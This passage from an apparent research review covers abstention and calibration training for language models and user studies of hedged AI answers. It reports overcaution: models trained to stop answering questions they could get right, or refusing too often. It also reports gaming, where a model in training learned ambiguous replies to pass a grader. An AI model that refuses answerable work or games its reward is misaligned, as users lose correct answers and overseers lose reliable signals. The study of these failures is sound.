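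One likely reason for the extra errors is that KARL treats a model as knowing a fact if at least one of eight attempts is right. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each attempt meets this criterion about 57% of the time, and KARL then penalizes it for abstaining on a question it usually gets wrong.

The method also requires enough training questions on which abstaining is the better choice. When the original model could already answer about 90% of the training questions, the trained model abstained on only 0.5% of test questions and got 51% wrong.

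*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three fixed rewards but then adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of abstaining, where p is the share of right answers among the attempts in a group. This discourages abstention on easy questions, but when every attempt in a group is wrong, it adds 1 and so strengthens the push toward abstention that Gao and colleagues want to weaken. The evidence that the adjustment helps is weak, since it beat the fixed rewards on only 17 of 31 question sets in a single training run.

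### Why the usual safeguard fails

Developers normally add a KL penalty, which discourages training from moving a model too far from the original. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that, under certain conditions, this penalty does not keep a model from abstaining altogether.

They describe the choice between answering and abstaining by v, the log-odds of answering. For a single question, training changes v in proportion to

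p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here p is the probability of answering, m is the expected score for answering, v₀ is the original log-odds and β is the strength of the penalty. The reward contributes the term m, and the penalty contributes β(v − v₀), which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Both terms are multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. As the model stops answering, the effect of the penalty therefore weakens along with that of the reward.

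This wouldn't matter much for one question on its own, because v would settle near the right decision. The collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average, abstaining is an action the model chooses during training, and the questions share the internal signal behind that choice. Hard questions can then push down the probability of answering easy ones. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero from below, so a developer watching it would see steady improvement. The gap to zero shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps.

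Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also erase the intended penalty for errors. A 9-point penalty for wrong answers should make the model answer only when it is more than 90% confident. But in a group with one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 9 points or 1. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. So once the model answers less than about once per group, it is trained as if the threshold were 50%.

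Che and colleagues tested the collapse by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. They tracked 500 questions that the model could usually answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. Training on the hard questions had therefore caused the model to stop answering questions it could get right.

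A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed just as quickly in a single run but started answering again after more than 6,000 steps. Both models had to begin each reply with a word that signalled either an answer or a refusal, and Che and colleagues did not test refusals in free wording. They also chose the mixture of questions to meet their conditions. Other training data may not meet those conditions, which could explain why TruthRL reported good results with a similar reward.

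### How much to reward abstention

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option. They set the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward r for abstaining. With these rewards, a model should answer when its probability of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The model columns give the percentages of right, wrong and "I don't know" replies.

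| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The best reward for one model did not work for the other. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen made 17 fewer errors per 100 questions than before training but also gave 17 fewer right answers, while Granite stopped answering entirely. With a reward of 0, Qwen gave about 10 fewer right answers and made as many errors as before.

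The difference between the models fits Che and colleagues' first condition. Without the extra option, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right, so answering everything would score about −0.06 per question. That is less than the reward for abstaining in the two settings where Granite mostly abstained (0 and 0.3). Qwen got 67.5% right, so answering everything would score 0.35, more than the reward for abstaining in any setting. But the test had only about 100 questions, so chance could account for the smaller differences in the table.

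Before training, Granite almost never produced "I don't know" in response to open-ended mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that the model already produces, so the trained model still never abstained. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, this model answered 35% of problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. The untrained model answered 46% correctly and 54% incorrectly.

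### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers only when the model is in use. Their reward, like RLCR's, combines a reward for correctness with a Brier penalty, but they show that a correct answer should earn more than RLCR's 1 point. With equal weights, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence gets no training signal to improve.

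When a correct answer earned 2 points, Qwen2.5-7B ended up answering 98% of questions, and 94% of its answers were right. This was a single run, and a probe read the model's confidence from its internal activity, so the result may not carry over to percentages that a model states in words.

Wu and colleagues adopted a similar design after failing to train abstention directly. In that attempt, they followed Kalai and colleagues' proposal by putting a randomly chosen threshold t in each prompt and setting the penalty for errors to match. The threshold had little effect on the trained model, which refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

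They then had the model state a confidence q with each answer and calculated its average reward over all possible thresholds. At threshold t, the model would answer if q is at least t and abstain otherwise. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which equals the expected reward for answering when the chance of being right is exactly t. Averaging over every t from 0 to 1 gives

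Right answer: 2q − q²

Wrong answer: −q²

This is exactly the reward RLCR uses, so training with a Brier penalty is equivalent to preparing a model for every threshold at once, without having to mention any of them.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on mathematics problems. The model's calibration error on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, fell from 0.821 to 0.459. That is almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451, though GPT-5 was far better calibrated than either. The trained model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, about a tenth of Gemini's share.

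Gemini's stated confidence was also a weak baseline. If the small model abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would choose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of the SimpleQA questions, whereas always abstaining would be correct on 94%. The model would still answer at least 40% of the questions incorrectly. On difficult mathematics problems, which were closer to its training, it chose correctly 78% of the time.

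### Filtering answers afterwards

Terven and colleagues compared trained abstention with filters that leave the answering model unchanged. One filter used Qwen3-14B's own P(True) scores, and the other used the copy they had trained to judge answers. For a threshold t, they scored a right answer 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one −0.85. The table shows scores averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

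| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Share of those answers wrong | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that states the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best trained abstention | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Filter with P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Filter with trained judge | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

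The trained judge had the best score on TriviaQA, which supplied its training questions. On NQ-Open, every method scored worse than always abstaining.

Reinforcement learning looks worse in the table than it should, because its runs used 504 training questions and the judge used 2,000. Terven and colleagues ran each of four versions three times, and the results varied so much that which version did better changed from run to run. A weakness in the reward may have contributed. If every reply in a group is an answer rather than an abstention, changing the threshold shifts all the rewards by the same amount, so the model learns nothing about how much an error matters.

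An answer that a filter withholds is also still available to the developer, who could check whether the year in a doubtful date passes the threshold and give only the year. Terven and colleagues didn't try this.

### Instructions that state the cost of an error

Instructions can encourage models to abstain without any training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that asked for a confidence score, listed five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence", and stated the payoff for each kind of reply. In the main version, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0.4. Whenever a model abstained, they asked for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right or a wrong answer.

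On PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions without special instructions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and still gave 81% of those that would have been right. But filtering its answers by stated confidence did slightly better, with 32% wrong at the same share of questions answered. For Llama-3-8B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM did better than filtering.

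The models didn't adjust to the payoffs as a model seeking the highest score would. At the main payoffs, such a model should answer if it is more than 70% sure. With a penalty of 100 for errors, it should answer only if it is more than 99.4% sure, yet the share of wrong answers barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, it should never have answered. GPT-5 mini still gave about two thirds as many right answers as before, although the share of wrong answers fell to 28.5%.

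The numbers therefore seem to act as a general cue for caution rather than as a penalty that the model factors into its answers. Wu and colleagues' failed training and Terven and colleagues' results with threshold prompts also suggest this. This weakens the case for relying on a stated penalty alone, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them abstain less. Their benchmark, AbstentionBench, has more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, mostly because the question has no definite answer rather than because the model lacks a fact. In one, the user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Two reasoning models abstained on such questions 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from.

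The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions but no more likely to abstain on unanswerable ones, and sometimes less likely. Doubt often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding definite, checkable answers causes this failure. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

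Their models date from 2024 and early 2025. Pan and colleagues later tested newer ones on parts of AbstentionBench. The table shows how often each model abstained when it should have.

| Kind of question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known answer | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Missing details in a mathematics problem | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premise | 56% | 59% | 67% |
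| Outdated information | 73% | 36% | 20% |

These models still missed about a third of the incomplete mathematics problems. The low figures for outdated information are harder to interpret, because the correct label depends on when a model's training data ended, and newer models may know the current answers. Pan and colleagues did not compare the models with versions without reasoning training, so the results don't show whether that training still weakens abstention. Newer models have since replaced all three.

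### What happens to a half-known fact

None of the three-way rewards has a separate value for a partial answer such as "1958". If the grader requires a full date, the year alone scores −1, the same as a date with an invented day. "1958, but I don't know the day" scores a little higher, because Gao and colleagues' program counts any reply containing a phrase such as "I don't know" as an abstention, whether or not it also gives the year.

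They adopted this rule because, when a language model sorted replies into all three categories, the model in training learned to write ambiguous ones that could pass as either right or uncertain. But the rule also discards useful information. When asked what type of database Library Literature and Information Science is, Llama, after training with the three fixed rewards, replied that the database indexes articles on library science but said it didn't know the specific type. This counted as an abstention, although a reader would learn more from it than from a bare "I don't know".

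The example shows that such training doesn't always make a model discard partial knowledge, but nothing in the reward encourages keeping it. AbstentionBench also counts a reply that answers only part of a question as an abstention. Gao and colleagues call their three categories coarse, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture partial answers.

InFact, unlike most of the training methods described so far, gives less credit for less detailed answers. Applying the same idea to the group calculation would change the result. Suppose that, of eight replies about Bils, four give a wrong day, two abstain and two give only the year, "1958". Suppose also that the year earns 0.54, its credit on Ellinger and Groh's log scale. The year then has an advantage of +1.37 and abstaining has +0.55, so training would favour the year.

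This works only if the model sometimes answers with the year alone. If it always gives a full date or "I don't know", there is no partial answer to reward, just as Granite had no abstentions to learn from in mathematics. A developer could first train the model on a small number of less detailed answers, such as the ones Ellinger and Groh derive from agreement among samples, and then use reinforcement learning to adjust when it gives them.

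## Whether these answers reduce harmful mistakes

Reducing false statements, false beliefs and harm are separate effects, and each needs its own kind of evidence. A model that answers "1958" instead of an incorrect "22 March 1958" makes one fewer false statement. This may not reduce the number of readers who believe something false, because some readers would have checked the full date or ignored it. It may not prevent harm either, because a wrong birthday rarely matters.

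The first claim has good support, and testing it requires only a model's output and a reliable reference. For example, Goren and colleagues reduced the share of unsupported claims in biographies from all five models they tested, though the biographies lost some detail. Testing the second claim requires experiments with readers. Testing the third requires records of what happened to people afterwards, such as medication errors, missed deadlines or lost money. None of the experiments described below collected such records, because their participants only answered test questions. Another model usually preferred the edited biographies, but that doesn't show that they reduce harm.

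### First-person doubt and medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer. Three groups saw replies from a fictional search assistant, based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot, and a fourth group had no AI. Four of the eight replies were wrong. In two of the AI groups, half the replies began with an expression of doubt, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's not clear, but"). Everyone could consult other sources.

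| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answers | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person doubt raised people's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The gain from impersonal doubt was smaller and could be due to chance. People without the AI were the most accurate, mainly because it had not misled them. On questions the AI got wrong, they were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who saw its unhedged replies. On questions it got right, the figures were 77.9% and 88.5%. If these percentages held for a better system, it would have to be right about 75% of the time before access to it improved people's answers.

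The researchers in this experiment chose at random which replies to hedge, so the hedges can't have helped anyone pick out the wrong answers. They seem to have made people more careful in general. When the AI was wrong, people in the group with first-person doubt answered correctly 52.0% of the time if it hedged and 43.6% of the time if it did not, which is still well above 33.0%. General caution helps when half the replies are wrong, but with a system that is right 95% of the time, it would mostly slow readers down.

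This is still the best evidence here that a few words of doubt can stop people from accepting a false answer. Microsoft now suggests in its design guidance that systems express doubt in the first person. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with a system's actual users.

### Doubt about single steps and words

A later experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), supports that warning. It also used eight medical questions and an AI that was wrong on four of them. The 192 participants could follow links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw it as a score for the whole reply, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words. This time the scores came from the model itself, GPT-4o mini, so they should have carried some information.

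None of the three displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without them and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them. Scores for each step made people less likely to check the reply. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the detailed display let people judge the reply without leaving it. One participant said the AI tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

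Shading on single words is the closest of these displays to a reply such as "March 1879, possibly the 10th", because it can show which part is doubtful. It raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. This is only weak evidence against hedging one detail in words, because the shading came from word probabilities, and many of the shaded words may have reflected a choice of wording rather than a doubtful fact. The estimates were also often overconfident. The experiment tests what developers can readily display today, and more accurate estimates might produce better results.

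### What readers can tell from the wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a model's replies convey its confidence to readers. Across two experiments, 301 people each read replies to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each reply was right. The replies came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

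The second experiment varied the wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and readers' estimates followed it closely. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence gave readers more accurate beliefs about the model but did not improve their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, but the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Readers who learn that an answer is doubtful can do better only if they have another source or know something about the subject. These participants had little besides the model's reply, whereas participants in Kim and colleagues' study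 could look things up.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who receive AI advice are less willing to say they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy earns a reward. So if a model guesses, some readers will pass the guess on as an answer.

### Confident errors change how readers take later hedges

People read an answer without a hedge as a confident one. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people questions about little-known capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's reply. People chose to rely on the AI about 90% of the time when the reply began with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it began with a plain "The answer is". When it began with an expression of doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

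Readers will probably take a coarser answer such as "1958" as certain, because it states no doubt. A developer who replaces a doubtful exact date with a year therefore has to be right about the year.

Three further groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored nothing. When the AI was always right when it sounded sure and always wrong when it sounded unsure, people made the right choice 97% of the time. In another group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and was reliable after that. People in this group made the right choice in only 86% of the later rounds. They also relied on hedged answers, all of which were wrong, 9% of the time, compared with 3% among people who had seen no confident errors.

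In the last group, the AI hedged five correct answers. Accuracy was 66% in the affected rounds but recovered to 98% afterwards, so a few unnecessary hedges did less lasting damage than a few confident errors. The exact figures are uncertain because the groups were small and Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones. The game also had no partial answers.

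### Coarser biographies

Of these experiments, only *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) gave readers less specific answers. Do and Geyer asked 148 IBM employees to imagine they were journalists writing about little-known people. Each participant read four biographies by ChatGPT, in which about 43% of the claims were false on average. After each one, they judged whether a particular statement about the person was correct, with a link to Wikipedia available. Five groups each saw the false claims treated in a different way.

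| Treatment of the biography | Right judgements | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | Rated completeness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| False claims highlighted | 66% | 3.23 | 3.39 |
| True claims highlighted | 78% | 3.31 | 3.61 |
| False claims removed | 86% | 3.87 | 3.07 |
| False claims made vaguer | 90% | 3.87 | 3.43 |

In the last group, "he moved to Paris in 1950" might become "he moved to another country in the 1950s". Readers of these vaguer biographies judged statements significantly more accurately than readers who saw the false claims highlighted. Their 12-point advantage over readers of unchanged biographies and 4-point advantage over readers of biographies with the false claims removed were not statistically significant. The results therefore favour hiding false details over marking them, but they don't show that making a claim vaguer helps readers more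 than deleting it.

Highlighting did surprisingly badly, given that the highlights were always correct. Some readers may not have understood why a system would display claims it had marked as doubtful. Do and Geyer cite an earlier study of programming assistants, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which this confused people.

The conditions were much more favourable than a real system could offer. Human annotators had already identified the false claims, and the researchers corrected the vaguer versions by hand. A real system would leave some false claims untouched and make some true ones vaguer. Readers would then place the extra trust in a text that still contained errors. Do and Geyer similarly exclude flawed systems and high-stakes decisions from their conclusions.

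### Why a near miss can seem better than a wide range

None of these experiments tested numerical ranges, but older research on human estimates suggests that readers will often resist wide ranges. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) report three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference. They describe a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, which can lead people to prefer a narrow estimate that is slightly wrong to a wide one that is right.

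This preference can be reasonable. Suppose a theatre opened in 1925, and one person says "between 1900 and 1920" while another says "between 1800 and 1950". Only the second range contains the true year, but the first gives a better idea of when the theatre opened. The first also has a better Winkler score for 90% ranges (120 versus 150, where lower is better).

People asked for a range with a given probability of containing the answer usually make it too narrow, and the standard explanation is that they are overconfident. In an online essay, Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author use the same trade-off to question this explanation. They suggest that people are trying to give a guess that is broad enough to be right and narrow enough to be useful. This might explain why some students in Ackerman and Goldsmith's experiment knowingly gave ranges that were too narrow. Whatever the reason, a range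 that is too narrow can still mislead someone who relies on it.

The theatre example also assumes that we know the true year. Someone who doesn't know it sees only that one range is narrow and the other is wide, and may take the narrow one as a sign of knowledge. Training can reinforce this preference, because developers often train models on people's ratings of replies. Zhou and colleagues examined a program trained on such ratings to score replies. On average, it gave plain answers 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. A model trained to score highly on this program would learn to leave out expressions of uncertainty.

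Yaniv and Foster (1997) argue that an estimate should be judged as communication between the person who makes it and the person who uses it. On this view, no level of detail is best for every reader. How far off an answer can be before it does damage depends on how the reader will use it.

### How stakes and checking change the threshold

Let B be the benefit of acting on a right answer and C the harm of acting on a wrong one. Let v be the chance that the reader catches an error before acting on it. An answer with probability p of being right is then better than no answer if

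pB > (1 − p)(1 − v)C

Writing k for C/B, this becomes

p > k(1 − v) / (1 + k(1 − v))

This is the answering threshold from graded tests, with the penalty for errors reduced by the share that readers catch. The next table uses invented values of k to show how the threshold changes.

| Use of the answer | k | Nobody catches errors | Readers catch half | Readers catch nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
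| Historical date | 1 | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| Filing deadline | 20 | 95% | 91% | 67% |
| Drug dose | 100 | 99% | 98% | 91% |

The formula leaves out the time spent checking answers and the right answers that readers wrongly reject. It also counts "no answer" as neutral, although someone who gets no answer may find a better or worse source.

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" lowers the threshold by making readers more likely to catch errors, though it seems to offer little protection when a single error can do serious damage. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people given a wrong reply still got the question right 33% of the time when the reply had no hedge, and 52% of the time when it expressed first-person doubt. Using these figures for v, the hedge lowers the threshold from 40% to 32% for a historical date, but only from 98.5% to 98.0% for a drug dose. These estimates are rough because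 people can get a yes-or-no question right by luck.

### A date, a dose and a deadline

A historical date is the easiest case. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to someone having been born in 1958 but has no information about the day. The answer "1958" is well above the threshold, and most readers can use it to place the person in a generation or narrow an archive search. An error does little harm, and someone will probably correct it later. A guess at the day has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, which is below the threshold even if readers catch nine errors in ten.

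A less detailed answer about a drug dose can be true and still lead to harm. Suppose the right dose is 10 mg, and a model is 80% sure of that figure and 99% sure that the dose is between 5 and 50 mg. A reader who is given the range still has to choose a number, and 50 mg would be five times the right dose. The 99% threshold should therefore apply to the probability that the reader will take a safe dose, which may be far lower than the probability that the range is correct.

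Here a model should usually withhold the number and say where to find it, such as the package leaflet or a pharmacist. It can still share what it knows, for example that the dose depends on body weight. Do and Geyer likewise suggest that health decisions may need so much precision that they leave little or no room for vague wording. The range has one good use, catching large mistakes. A nurse about to give 100 mg who reads that the dose is never above 50 mg has a reason to stop and check.

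Unlike a dose, a filing deadline is usually safe to underestimate. Filing an appeal two weeks early usually does little harm, while filing it a day late can lose the case. If the deadline is 30 days, "about a month" is a fair description, but someone who relies on it might file on day 31. A cautious lower limit is more useful. If a model's 90% range is 21 to 35 days, it could say "Treat it as 21 days until you have confirmed it with the court."

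If the range is calibrated, there is about a 5% chance that the true deadline is even shorter. Models' ranges are usually too narrow, so the real chance is probably higher, and the reply needs to include the advice to confirm. It should also mention any other uncertainty, such as whether the period starts when the court issues its decision or when the person receives it.

Another legal case shows how vagueness can protect a reader. Kim and colleagues describe a lawyer who filed a brief in 2023 that included fake judicial opinions generated by ChatGPT. A reply such as "some courts have accepted this argument" might also have been false, but the lawyer could not have cited it as a case and would have had to look for a real one. "About a month" is more dangerous because a reader can act on it without looking anything up.

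### What caution costs readers

The most direct drawback of withholding answers is that readers lose useful information. When the AI in Kim and colleagues' experiment was right, people who saw its unhedged replies did about 11 points better than people without it. Withholding those replies would have removed that advantage. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a large cut in errors also eliminated about half of the right answers.

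Hedging can also make people less likely to accept right answers. The share of people who accepted a right reply fell from 92.2% to 89.2% with first-person doubt and from 94.8% to 83.1% with impersonal doubt. This analysis was exploratory, so the difference between the two wordings may not be real.

Do and Geyer describe a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues that compared users' reactions to several kinds of refusal. People were less frustrated and more satisfied when the model said it couldn't give specifics on one thing but could discuss another than when it simply refused. That response resembles a partial answer such as "1958, but I don't know the day", although the study measured satisfaction and not whether people made better decisions.

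Readers may also stop paying attention to doubt if they see it everywhere. Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept wrong answers despite the general warnings on major chatbots. In Kim and colleagues' study, most participants thought that the system hedged because it had trouble with the question, but a few suspected that it hedged to avoid blame. Participants who saw first-person doubt were also less keen to use the system again. If they switched to a more confident but less accurate one, the hedges would have led to more mistakes, but none of these studies followed people for long enough to show whether this happens.

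Models know less about people and places that appear rarely in their training text, so a rule that matches detail to confidence gives less detail about them. A reader might get Einstein's full date of birth but only a decade of birth for a scientist from a country with fewer online records, or a street address for a school in London but only a district for one in an Indian town. Even if every statement were true and the error rate were the same for both groups, answers about the less documented group could be much less useful.

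Lowering the threshold for obscure subjects would replace missing details with invented ones, which are harder to catch because there are fewer sources to check them against. A better remedy is to let the model search, or to train it on better records. Developers could also report separately how much correct detail a model gives for well-known and obscure subjects, since the difference does not show in an average accuracy figure.

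The gap matters most for questions that need precise answers. Training text probably covers the filing rules of a small local court less well than those of a national supreme court, and a medicine sold in only a few countries less well than one sold widely. People who ask about such rules or medicines are more likely to get a coarse answer, which is less useful to them than it would be to someone asking about a date in history.
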